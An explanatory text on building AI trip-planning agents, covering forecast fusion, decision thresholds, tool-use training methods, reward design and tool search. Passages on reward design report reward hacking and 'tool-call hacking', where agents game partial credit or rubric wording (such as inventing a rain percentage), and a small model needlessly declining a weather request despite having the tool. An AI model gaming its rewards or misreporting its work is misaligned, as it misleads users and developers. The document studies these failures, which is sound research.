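Sometimes an agent has two estimates of the same quantity. Suppose one weather service forecasts 20 ± 1 degrees and another 23 ± 2, where the number after the ± is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error. *Inverse-variance weighting* gives each forecast a weight of one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The weights here are 1/1² = 1 and 1/2² = 0.25, so the combined forecast is

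(1 × 20 + 0.25 × 23) / (1 + 0.25) = 20.6 degrees

Its standard deviation is √(1/1.25), or about 0.9, slightly better than the first forecast alone.

This works only if neither forecast is systematically too high or too low and their errors are independent. But many weather apps don't run their own forecasting models, and two apps may resell forecasts from the same model. Their numbers can still differ, perhaps because one app updated later or adjusted the figure for altitude. The agent would then report ±0.9 even though the second app added almost no information.

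If the errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together, the best weight for the first forecast is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations. With ρ = 0, this gives the first forecast a weight of 0.8 and the same 20.6 degrees as before. With ρ = 0.5, it gives (4 − 1) / (5 − 2) = 1, so the best estimate is 20 degrees and the second forecast counts for nothing. A modest amount of shared error is enough to make the less accurate forecast worthless here.

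A simpler rule applies when several sources are equally accurate and their errors are normally distributed. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) takes this rule from earlier statistical work. If the correlation between the sources' errors is ρ, k sources are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Five weather apps whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent apps. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about groups of agents. Three agents that rely on one upstream tool may supply much less independent information than their three messages suggest.

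Shao and colleagues tested whether language models make this correction. They gave four models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in nearly all 2,976 cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did much worse. When three reports only repeated each other and should have counted as one, it gave them the weight of about 2.9 independent reports.

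The researchers also tried to fix this by telling the models to count each source only once. This helped Haiku when the reports were pure repetition. It made Opus and Sol worse whenever the reports held some new information, because they followed the instruction and ignored that information. The instruction may therefore be too strict for two weather apps that share a model but make their own local corrections.

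A trip planner rarely knows the correlation between two weather apps. In a follow-up on 998 cases, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words. Opus matched the exact probability in 319 cases and Sol in 435, while both matched it in all 998 when they had the numbers. Part of that drop was unavoidable because the models had less information, but it still suggests that developers should find out where each service gets its data and tell the model.

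Some models ignore notes saying that several reports share a source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two models run locally accepted far more false claims when three outlets repeated them than when one did, with or without such a note. Gemini 2.5 Pro did follow the notes. Without one, it accepted claims in three differently worded reports every time, but claims in three identical copies only 76% of the time. Resold forecasts usually differ in wording and layout, so they look more like the differently worded reports. It is safer to remove known duplicates before the model reads them.

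### From a probability to advice

A user asking about rain usually wants to know what to do about it. The standard method is to weigh the probability against the cost of each mistake. If an unnecessary precaution costs c₁ and a missing one costs c₂, the precaution is worthwhile when the probability is above

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Suppose the café has tables inside and on a terrace. On a scale of how much the user would mind each outcome, sitting inside on a dry evening scores, say, 2 points and getting soaked on the terrace scores 8. The user should then book inside if the chance of rain is above 2/(2+8), or 20%, so a 30% chance is enough. Someone who minds both equally has a threshold of 50% and should book the terrace. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) applies the same principle to judge weather models by the decisions people would base on their forecasts. It combines each forecast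 with a cost function to find the action with the lowest expected cost.

Language models sometimes get this last step wrong. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguished between bad decisions that start from a wrong probability and those that come from choosing the wrong action for a given probability. When they gave GPT-5.5 the probability and the costs directly, it reliably chose the right action if it could reason first. With reasoning switched off, it was right only 87 to 90% of the time, whereas a line of code would be right every time.

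In one of their tests, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read short descriptions of atmospheric conditions, estimated the probability of hail and decided whether to issue a warning. Most of the loss came from wrong probabilities. Training the model to estimate better probabilities improved its decisions much more when its estimate was still in the context as it chose than when the researchers asked for the estimate and the decision separately. A trip planner can avoid estimating the probability, the harder half of this task, by taking it from a weather service, and it should keep that number in the context until it decides.

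Much travel software has no probabilities to pass on. *An Eco-Friendly Tourism Trip Planner Driven by Z-Number Uncertainty* (2026) criticises recent planners for giving travel time as a single number, with at most a vague remark that traffic may be heavy. *Trip+* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, also checks whether an agent moves outdoor visits away from rainy periods, but the weather data it lists are conditions, temperatures, and amounts and hours of rain, not probabilities. By contrast, the 45 travel tasks in *PlanU* (2025) use an on-time rate of 80.76% for flights, and a delay can ruin later parts of the plan. At that rate, the chance that both flights in a two-flight itinerary are on time is only 65%, if delays are independent.

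### Which steps suit the model?

*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes transport systems in which the language model handles coordination while specialised programs, such as traffic simulators, do the calculations. This division of work also suits a trip planner.

A routing algorithm should find the fastest route, because it can search millions of road segments once it has a travel time for each. Ordinary code should convert units and time zones, check coordinates, add up driving times and select the forecast hour. It can also do the arithmetic in the examples above, including calculating the decision threshold once somebody has supplied the costs. Each of these steps has one right answer, and a programmer can test it.

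The model is more useful when the request is vague. It can infer that "the coast" means the town the user mentioned earlier, that "by six" is a deadline, and that a user with a small child probably minds rain more than most. If the request is still unclear, it can prompt the user for clarification. Weighing bad outcomes is harder, because few users would put a number on how much they mind getting wet. The model can propose a number based on what the user has said, and the code can then check whether the advice would change if that guess were somewhat wrong.

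The model usually writes the final answer too, and it can change numbers as it does so. Google warns developers that a model's final response may not contain the exact information its map tools returned. *AFDBench* (2026) had models write forecast discussions, the technical summaries that US forecasters publish, from supplied weather data. Open models scored about 0.88 for faithfulness to the data, and further training raised one small model to 0.94, which still leaves room for wrong figures.

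Models find it even harder to put probabilities into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities for events such as floods. The models had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. These differ because a 60% chance of rain may be a settled forecast or one that could drop to 20% at the next update. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty (0.57 under a different scoring method). Most of the other models, many of them small, did poorly on both. Giving the models ready-made summary figures didn't help, so the hard part seems to be choosing the words.

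All nine models also tended to overstate likelihood, although GPT-5.4 did so by only about one percentage point on average. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found a related bias in how models interpret probability words. They rank the words much as people do but take them to mean somewhat higher probabilities. The words themselves are imprecise. In the National Weather Service's table, "chance" covers 30 to 50%, so a user with a threshold of 40% couldn't tell from the word whether to book inside.

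A developer can avoid much of this by having code insert the figures and the model write the surrounding text. For the coast trip, the answer might be: "You'll probably arrive around 6:25, though it could be anywhere from 5:50 to 6:50. There's a 60% chance of rain between six and seven, so I'd book a table inside."

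## How do models learn to use tools?

Answering the coast question took three calls in the right order, and one of them needed an option that wasn't in the question. A language model can't do this reliably after only its basic training. Its training text describes forecasts and route planners but gives it little practice in writing a call, stopping and using the result. Developers teach this through further training. In early 2023 their main difficulty was finding enough examples of good calls. Since then, many have trained models by scoring their attempts at whole tasks, so what the models learn depends heavily on how those attempts are scored.

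### Toolformer's filter

Schick and colleagues wanted Toolformer to learn without people labelling useful tool calls, partly because a call that looks useful to a person may not help a model. They started with web pages and GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. Given a few examples, GPT-J inserted possible tool calls into the pages. The researchers ran the calls and kept only those that made the following text easier to predict.

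They measured this with the *loss*, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. For a call at position i, the loss is

Lᵢ(z) = −(sum of wⱼ₋ᵢ × log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁) for j = i to n)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the text, and z is any extra text that the model reads first. The term p(xⱼ | …) is the probability the model gives to token xⱼ after reading z and all the earlier tokens. The weights w fall from 1/3 for the first token after the call to 1/15 for the fifth, and are zero after that, so a call has to help almost immediately. The filter compares two losses:

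L⁺ = Lᵢ(the call and its result)

L⁻ = the smaller of Lᵢ(nothing) and Lᵢ(the call without its result)

It keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold the researchers set for each tool. Because L⁻ includes the call without its result, this test removes calls that help only because their wording hints at the answer.

On a page that gave the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres, a call asking for the length returned that figure and lowered the loss by 2.08. In a medical text about 85 patients (23%), a call that divided 85 by 23 scored −0.02, because the result had nothing to do with the next words. The filter made mistakes. A search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92 even though it returned an irrelevant paragraph about a 1971 pop single. A sensible request for the date, just before the words "Easter Egg Hunt", scored only 0.33, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove it and keep the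 irrelevant search.

Training GPT-J on the calls that passed the filter worked well for its time. The resulting model, Toolformer, solved 40.4% of one set of arithmetic problems, compared with 14.8% without its tools and 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger.

But Toolformer couldn't have answered the coast question. The researchers had generated the calls for each tool separately, so the training data contained no examples of one call using another's result. The model also couldn't refine a search that returned poor results. The method was inefficient too, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

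Live data is also hard to use with this method, because the filter favors calls that help predict text somebody has already written. The calendar tool therefore had to return a date that suited each page, such as 9 March 2017. A live traffic service can't report what traffic was like when an old web page was written.

### Copying good trajectories

A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results on one task. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect successful trajectories from people or stronger models and train a model to reproduce the steps. A trajectory for the coast trip would contain all three calls in order, which gives the model an example of chained calls that Toolformer's data lacked.

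In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) tested how well this kind of copying works. They fine-tuned small models on 4,000 examples and measured them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls. The smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved from 19.4% to 40.7%. The larger Qwen2.5-7B fell from 42.0% to 36.5%, and its accuracy on questions that required web searches fell from 69.6% to 30.4%.

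A model fine-tuned on recorded trajectories can copy their surface patterns without learning the judgement behind them. In one example from Qian and colleagues, a fine-tuned model wrote "but wait", a phrase that appeared often in the recorded reasoning, but then failed to reject an unsuitable tool. *MATCH* (2026) notes that this kind of training also generalises poorly to tools and arguments that the model hasn't seen. And if the recordings contain no mistakes, the model gets no examples of how to recover from one, such as picking the wrong café.

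### Learning by trial

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, software gives the attempt a score called a *reward*, and training makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. A common version for tool use is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

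Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + η)

The reward of attempt i is rᵢ, the mean reward of the group is μ, and the standard deviation is σ. The tiny constant η prevents division by zero.

Suppose an agent attempts the coast question four times. On each attempt, it earns a quarter of a point each for finding the right café, requesting live traffic, requesting the forecast for the hour of arrival, and giving the closing time. The rewards in the table have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.395.

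| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did all four | 1.00 | +1.26 |
| 2 | Left out only the closing time | 0.75 | +0.63 |
| 3 | Found the café and did none of the rest | 0.25 | −0.63 |
| 4 | Answered from memory | 0.00 | −1.26 |

Training then makes the steps in attempts 1 and 2 more likely and those in attempts 3 and 4 less likely. Each update is limited so that one lucky attempt doesn't change the model too much. In the formula in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), raising the probability of a token in a good attempt brings no further credit once that probability has risen by a factor of 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the token's probability started at 0.30, raising it above 0.36 in that update brings no further credit.

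Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so training reinforces both the good route request in attempt 2 and the failure to include the closing time. Attempts that include the closing time should have a higher advantage on average, but only over many groups.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers using GRPO don't need to train a second model to estimate how good an attempt is. But GRPO often needs many more attempts per task, because it compares each attempt only with the others. If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *ToolVision* (2026) points out that developers who discard questions on which every attempt fails may lose useful ones, since the model can solve some of them once it uses a tool.

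### What to reward

Qian and colleagues rewarded the parts of a call separately. An attempt earns 1 point if its output has the right format. A correctness score then compares the call with a recorded correct one, giving points for the tool's name, the names of the arguments and each argument's value. If R is the number of points earned and S the maximum possible, the correctness reward is

6 × R/S − 3

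which runs from −3 to 3, so the total runs from −3 to 4.

The route request for the coast trip has four arguments: origin, destination, travel mode and the traffic option. A perfect call earns 1 point for the tool's name, 1 for the argument names and 4 for the values, so S is 6. An agent that leaves out the traffic option earns 1 + 3/4 + 3 = 4.75 points, and its total reward, including the format point, is 2.75 out of 4. The agent gets partial credit, but less than if it had requested live traffic.

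Trained with this reward and no prior supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.4% on the leaderboard, 16 points above the original model. The effect depended on the model. Llama-3.2-3B scored about the same after reinforcement learning (44.1%) as after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples (44.2%). The trained Qwen model scored only 18.1% on conversations with several turns.

Partial credit mattered most for weaker models. When Qian and colleagues gave credit for correctness only if the whole set of calls was correct, the 1.5B model's score fell from 46.2% to 36.7%, while Qwen2.5-3B's fell by less than two percentage points. They also tried rewarding longer reasoning, which made the models write more but lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy to 33.2%.

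An agent can earn a higher reward without getting any better, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Partial credit allows this. In the route example, an agent that called the wrong tool with the same four arguments would lose only the point for the name and score 3, which is more than it would score for calling the right tool without live traffic.

If training rewards the right tool calls but doesn't penalise extra ones, a model can learn to make far too many. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a study of chemistry tools, a model trained this way made an average of 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed. In 97% of attempts, it used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer. Lowering the reward for unnecessary calls fixed the problem.

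The model in *S1-VL* (2026), which reasons about scientific images, instead stopped calling tools because its reward for efficient tool use gave full marks for making no calls. The corrected reward gave full marks for one call and less for two or more. That would not suit the coast question, which needs three calls.

Rewarding only the final answer gives the agent more freedom, but the developer must know the right answer. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) creates route requests with known answers. It starts with a random place on the Chinese map service Amap, selects three to nine sights within 50 km, and has a language model write a request for that trip. A checker can then compare the agent's route with the known stops.

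An agent can make well-formed tool calls and answer correctly without basing its reasoning on what the tools returned. For example, it could request a forecast, ignore it and still guess the weather correctly. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this *tool-call hacking*. One partial remedy is to reward tool use only when the final answer is correct. In tests for *OpenReward* (2025), agents searched too much when tool use was rewarded even when the answer was wrong, and too little when only the final answer was rewarded.

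Many travel questions have no single right answer. Developers can score answers to these questions with a *rubric*, a list of requirements that a language model checks one by one. A rubric can cover a whole itinerary, but an agent may learn to satisfy its wording without meeting its purpose. If one requirement is to mention the chance of rain, an invented percentage will pass unless the checking model compares it with the forecast.

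### ARISE-RL

*ARISE-RL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to train agents on travel planning with seven tools. Amap supplied place search, nearby search, directions and weather, and Google supplied web search. GPT-5-mini simulated the flight and train searches by answering from a fixed timetable.

The researchers trained two models together: a Generator, which writes travel questions with rubrics, and a Solver, which answers them. The Generator gets no reward unless it calls a tool before writing a question, which makes it less likely to require a visit to a museum that doesn't exist. It gets a bonus for questions of medium difficulty. The Solver tries each question eight times, and the bonus is highest if four attempts succeed, half as high for two or six, and zero for none or all eight. Medium-difficulty questions are the most useful for GRPO because the attempts get different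 scores.

The Solver's reward is 0.8 times the share of requirements it meets, plus 0.2 if it meets all of them. Meeting nine out of ten earns 0.72, and meeting all ten earns 1. The bonus makes fixing the last mistake worth more than fixing any earlier one, which matters because a single mistake in a travel plan may make the user miss a train.

In a third part of the method, another model reviews the Solver's attempts and writes advice, which might point out a missed constraint, and the Solver tries again with the advice in its context. If the average reward rises by more than 0.05, training moves the Solver towards behaving the same way without the advice. On the travel tasks, the advice clearly helped in 72.1% of groups and clearly hurt in 8.3%. Training on all of the advice, without checking whether it helped, worked hardly better than using no advice.

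Zhang and colleagues tested the result on 500 travel questions of their own. They compared it with larger models and with Dr. Zero and Absolute Zero, two other methods in which models create their own training tasks. These are the average pass rates over the five types of question:

| Model | Travel questions passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 47.0% |
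| Qwen3.5-9B with Absolute Zero | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with Dr. Zero | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with ARISE-RL | 59.9% |

The comparisons between versions of Qwen3.5-9B are the most informative, because the versions share a starting model, tools and judge. ARISE-RL improved results on all five types of question. The success rate rose from 43.8% to 58.7% on routes with several stops, but only from 26.3% to 34.2% on one-day itineraries.

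The comparison with commercial models is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 passed only 2.7% of the questions about routes with several stops, far fewer than the small untrained model. The rubrics specify which tools an agent should call, so GPT-5.2 may have failed some questions despite finding a good route in another way. The judge is also imperfect: on 50 travel answers, it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 77.9% of the time.

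### TOUMAII: learning from wrong calls

A model can also learn from mistakes by training on a good call and a bad one for the same request. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses such pairs to make the good call more likely relative to the bad one. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't need the model to make new attempts during training.

In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) released about 4.5 million of these pairs. The preferred responses come from an existing collection of tool-use conversations. For the rejected ones, the researchers gave six small models the same requests and kept the responses that differed from the preferred ones. They then scored them with Qian and colleagues' reward, rescaled from 0 to 1.

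In one conversation, a user needs a forecast for a meeting in Lisbon. The forecast tool replies in Portuguese that it can't find "Lisbon" and points to a list of available cities. The user suggests trying the correct name or coordinates. The preferred call changes the city to "Lisboa", while the rejected one, from Granite-4.1-3B, repeats "Lisbon". The preferred call in the previous turn also used "Lisbon", because the researchers selected successful conversations without requiring every call in them to be right.

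Another user is planning a trip to Tokyo and asks about temperatures. Granite-4.0-350M, a much smaller model, replies that it has no access to live weather data, although a weather tool is among those it was given. The preferred response calls the tool for Tokyo. The most common mistake of this smallest model was not calling any tool.

The score doesn't reflect how much a mistake matters. Repeating "Lisbon" scores 0.79, since only one of the two argument values is wrong. A request for the price of Bitcoin in "USD" instead of "usd" also scores 0.79, even though some services would accept either.

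Pötzsch and colleagues trained Granite-4.1-3B on samples of their data and compared it with the same model trained on ToolRM, an earlier collection from IBM. The scores are averages over four training runs.

| Leaderboard test | Untrained | ToolRM | TOUMAII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 37.8% | 36.0% | 37.0% |
| Requests contributed by users | 76.5% | 75.2% | 77.6% |
| Conversations with several turns | 23.0% | 21.0% | 21.2% |
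| Making no call when no tool fits | 76.0% | 77.0% | 67.5% |

TOUMAII did better than ToolRM overall but slightly worse than no training. The last row suggests one reason. The preferred response in TOUMAII is always a tool call, so the model gets no practice in deciding not to call a tool. Training away the refusal in the Tokyo example seems to have made the model too ready to call tools that don't fit.

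### Changing the schema instead

Small models often invent tool names. For example, a model may call get_forecast when the tool in the schema is lookup_weather. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) renamed the tools instead of changing the model.

Their method gives the model a description of a tool and asks it for a name 32 times. It then picks the suggestion that is close to the most others, on the theory that similar names appeared often in the model's training data. Two names are close if the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other is at most 20% of the length of the longest suggestion (three edits if that name has 15 characters). The same procedure renames the arguments, and software changes the new names back to the originals before it runs a call.

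Renaming the tools increased Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at recognising when no suitable tool was available from 43.6% to 60.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the number of invented tool names by 80%. When a task needed several tools, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 89.9% of the time with the new names, compared with 82.8% after fine-tuning on about 2,500 examples. Fine-tuning did slightly better at choosing tools for a particular kind of user.

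People tended to like the new names as well. "Figlet", a tool that turns text into decorative lettering, became "ascii_converter". But "ProductComparison" became the vaguer "compare_options".

Renaming helped much less on whole tasks. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 9.7% to 11.1%. In one comparison, constrained decoding, which can block invented names outright, worked better than renaming. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at choosing a tool from 49.5% to 78.1%, while renaming raised it to 55.2%. Larger models gain less from renaming on average because they invent fewer names.

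Renaming wouldn't fix the traffic problem in Google's route tool, because that comes from the tool's description, not its name.

### Practising on simulated services

Reinforcement learning needs many tool calls. Zhang and colleagues' Solver makes 16 attempts at each training question, with up to 40 rounds of tool use per attempt, so a single question could take 640 rounds. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) notes that real services are often too expensive and unreliable for this. Their results also change, so if a traffic jam clears between two attempts at the coast question, the second may score better through luck. An agent learning to book hotels also shouldn't practise by making real bookings.

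Training takes the fewest resources when it runs no tools. *SpaceTools* (2025) describes a version of this that splits recorded trajectories into single steps and rewards a call only if it exactly matches the recorded one. The agent never sees the result of its own call, so it can't learn to recover from a mistake. It also gets no reward for a valid alternative, such as giving the café's coordinates instead of its place ID.

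Stored replies are more realistic. *DeepTravel* (2025) trains AI travel agents with flight, rail, place and route data from the map service of DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. It saves the replies as the agent requests them and refreshes them every 24 hours. Researchers also replay recorded map data when they test agents, so that every agent gets the same conditions.

A language model can also simulate the service by making up a plausible reply to each call. According to *CM2* (2026), this has become the dominant approach to simulating tools for training. One model with 1.5 billion parameters can imitate more than 20,000 tools. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* uses an 8-billion-parameter model to write the tasks, play the user, simulate the tools and judge the results. This makes training cheap, but the agent may learn the simulating model's mistakes about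 how services behave.

Simulated services are usually simpler and less varied than real ones, so agents can learn habits that fail outside training, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into differences in what an agent observes, what it can do, how the world changes and what earns a reward.

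A trip planner could run into trouble with all four. It might never have practised with a reply in Portuguese or one that lacks a field. A provider may rename an argument or withdraw a tool after training. An agent trained on routes up to a day old has had no reason to recheck a driving time after ten minutes. Simulated services return planted instructions only if a developer includes them, so an agent may never have practised ignoring them. A judge can also give a high reward to a plan that gets the user to the café after it has closed.

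## How does an agent work with many tools and large datasets?

The coast question needed three of Google's six map tools, and their results fit in a few lines. A company's agent may have hundreds of tools, and their schemas alone can fill much of the context. Datasets can also be far too large to fit. A satellite image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels with four colour bands contains 400 million numbers. A city's road network with 100,000 segments would take about 2 million tokens at 20 tokens per segment, ten times a common context size of 200,000 tokens.

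### How the number of tools affects accuracy

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a setup in which the definitions of 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that tool schemas at the payments company PayPal once filled 70% of the context before the first user message. Agents leave most of their tools unused. In *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a study of 801 sessions with an agent that mostly read files and ran commands, the median session used 3 of 18 tools.

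Long tool lists also lead to wrong choices. *HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a user's request and a list that contained one correct tool. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all small models, picked the correct tool about 98% of the time from 10 tools and 88% from 100. Gemini's accuracy fell to 65% with 2,000 tools. These models are old, and the drop in accuracy varies widely between models. *LongFuncEval* (2025) measured drops of 7% to 85% as the number of tools grew. A longer context doesn't necessarily help. In *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model with a million-token context still did much worse when its tool list grew.

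Agents have particular trouble choosing between similar tools. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy, because near-duplicates crowded out the right one. A trip planner might have the same trouble with two weather tools if one gives the chance of rain for each hour and the other for a twelve-hour period.

Showing the model a short list seems the obvious remedy, but the list may leave out the right tool. The chance of success is

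P(right tool chosen) = P(it is in the list) × P(the model picks it, if it is in the list)

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 370 tools, comparing a fixed list of five with lists whose length a small program chose for each request. The program was trained with a reward of log₂(N/K) if its list of K tools out of N contained the right one, and zero otherwise, minus a small penalty for each extra tool it examined. Before the penalty, a list of two that contained the right tool earned about 7.5, and a list of five about 6.2.

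| | Always five tools | 2.2 tools on average |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool in the list | 84.2% | 76.9% |
| Model picks it, if listed | 87.1% | 93.1% |
| Right tool chosen overall | 73.3% | 71.7% |

For a capable model, a few unnecessary tools do less harm than a missing one. When the search had ranked the right tool first, the model chose correctly 94.9% of the time from five tools and 96.2% from the shorter lists. When the search had ranked it second to fifth, the model chose correctly 60.9% of the time from five tools and about 48% from the shorter lists. Repantis and colleagues took the second row as evidence that extra tools distract the model, but the two percentages cover different requests, since the list of five also contained the right tool for some harder ones.

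### Searching for tools on demand

With *tool search*, the host first loads little more than a search tool. For the coast question, the model might call it with the query "driving time with live traffic". The search compares the query with the names and descriptions of all available tools, and the host adds the schemas of the few best matches to the context. The model can then call compute_routes as usual.

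In Anthropic's example, tool search cut the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, a figure that includes the schemas of the tools found. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, it raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. PayPal's version cut the starting context from 140,200 tokens to 1,300, and a search took 0.57 seconds on average. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses tool search by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

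A poor tool search can make an agent less accurate than no search at all. When Laddha and colleagues searched 2,000 tools by keyword and showed Gemini the top ten, its accuracy fell from 65% to 59%, because the right tool was often missing. Searching by meaning instead raised accuracy to 76%. Keyword search fails on a request such as "Will I need a coat?", which shares no words with lookup_weather. But Laddha and colleagues used the user's own words as the query, and a model that writes its own query can search for "weather forecast" instead.

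Requests that need several tools are harder. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a search over 121 tools, some of them for weather. The top three results included at least one needed tool for 97.1% of requests, but only 59.6% of all the needed tools. For the coast question, such a search might return the weather tool and miss the route tool, so the agent should search again at each step. The agent also has to know that there are tools to search for, and Anthropic advises developers to list the kinds available in their instructions to the agent.

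An agent may not be able to choose between similar tools from their descriptions alone. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) presents a method in which separate branches of an agent find and try tools before the agent adopts any. The paper tests the method on a catalogue of 1,897 tools from two newer benchmarks, MCP-Atlas and PlanBench-XL.

Tool search adds a step, so Anthropic sees less benefit in it for agents with fewer than ten tools, such as one with only Google's six. Developers can also reduce the number of tools. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) recommends grouping them by what users want to do. For example, a single plan_drive tool could find a route and the forecast for the hour of arrival, and its programmer could set it to always use live traffic.

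### Skills

A *skill* is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, for one kind of task. The model first sees only the skill's name and a short description, and the host loads the rest when the model chooses the skill. An agent can therefore have many skills without using many tokens.

For the coast trip, the skill's description might be "Day trips by car with a fixed arrival time". Its full instructions could tell the model to check opening hours, request live traffic even if the user doesn't mention it, and get the forecast for the hour of arrival. The tools supply the data, and the skill explains how to use them together. Some companies now publish a skill alongside their MCP server.

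Skills can help or hurt, depending on the model and the app. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed skills for two apps and tested several models with and without them. With the skills, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 27.7% to 33.0% on tasks in Lark, a workplace app, but fell from 31.3% to 28.1% on the social network Rednote. Qwen3-235B improved on both.

For a single complicated tool, a developer can put sample calls in its schema. In Anthropic's tests, this raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. A sample call to compute_routes with the traffic option switched on could make the model more likely to use that option.

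### Calling tools from code

In Anthropic's *programmatic tool calling*, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, and the host runs it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what the program can do. The program pauses at each tool call until the host supplies the result. The model reads only the program's final output, so most tool results stay out of its context and it doesn't have to run again after every round of calls.

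Suppose the user would be happy with any of twelve beaches within reach by six, and wants the driest. In simplified form, the model might write:

```python
options = []
for beach in beaches:
    arrival = now + driving_time(home, beach, live_traffic=True)
    if arrival <= six_pm:
        rain = chance_of_rain(beach, arrival)
        options.append((rain, beach, arrival))
print(min(options, default="No beach within reach"))
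```

The program requests twelve driving times and up to twelve forecasts, but the model receives only one line, which gives a beach, its chance of rain and the arrival time. In Anthropic's example, a program checks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. It adds up more than 2,000 expenses, and only the two or three employees who overspent appear in the model's context.

On complex research tasks, Anthropic found that running tool calls from code cut average use from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, a drop of 37%. Accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, rose from 46.5% to 51.2%. An earlier Anthropic post, from November 2025, describes an agent that finds its tools as code files and reads only the files it needs, which cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. That larger saving is from one worked example, and most of it comes from schemas the agent never loads, so the 37%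 average is a better guide to what running calls from code saves. The internet company Cloudflare combines both ideas. Its MCP server has one tool for searching and one for running code, which together cover about 2,500 operations in roughly 1,000 tokens.

Developers have to secure and monitor the sandbox where the program runs, which is hardly worth the effort for a single forecast. The model may also miss errors in results it never reads. For example, if the program picks the beach with the lowest chance of rain and treats a missing figure as zero, it will pick the beach with the missing figure and report only a 0% chance of rain to the model.

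### Keeping data outside the context

Tool results can fill a context faster than tool schemas do. Results made up 79.4% of the bytes of conversation in the sessions that *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* examined. *LongFuncEval* also found that models became 7% to 91% worse at finding an answer in a tool's result as the result grew longer.

A host can copy a whole dataset into the context (*passing by copy*) or keep it elsewhere and give the model a short identifier (*passing by reference*). *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) compared the two on graphs, which are networks of points and links, much like road maps. Copied graphs with more than 1,000 points didn't fit in the context, so the system couldn't answer any questions about them. The model could still query the parts it needed when the graphs were passed by reference.

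Suppose an agent has to route a driver around a flood. It might make these calls, with invented tools and results:

```text
find_water(image="image_12")
  -> "water_7", 38 flooded areas

roads_in(areas="water_7", network="city_roads")
  -> "closed_3", 214 road segments

fastest_route(start, end, network="city_roads", avoid="closed_3")
  -> 105 minutes
```

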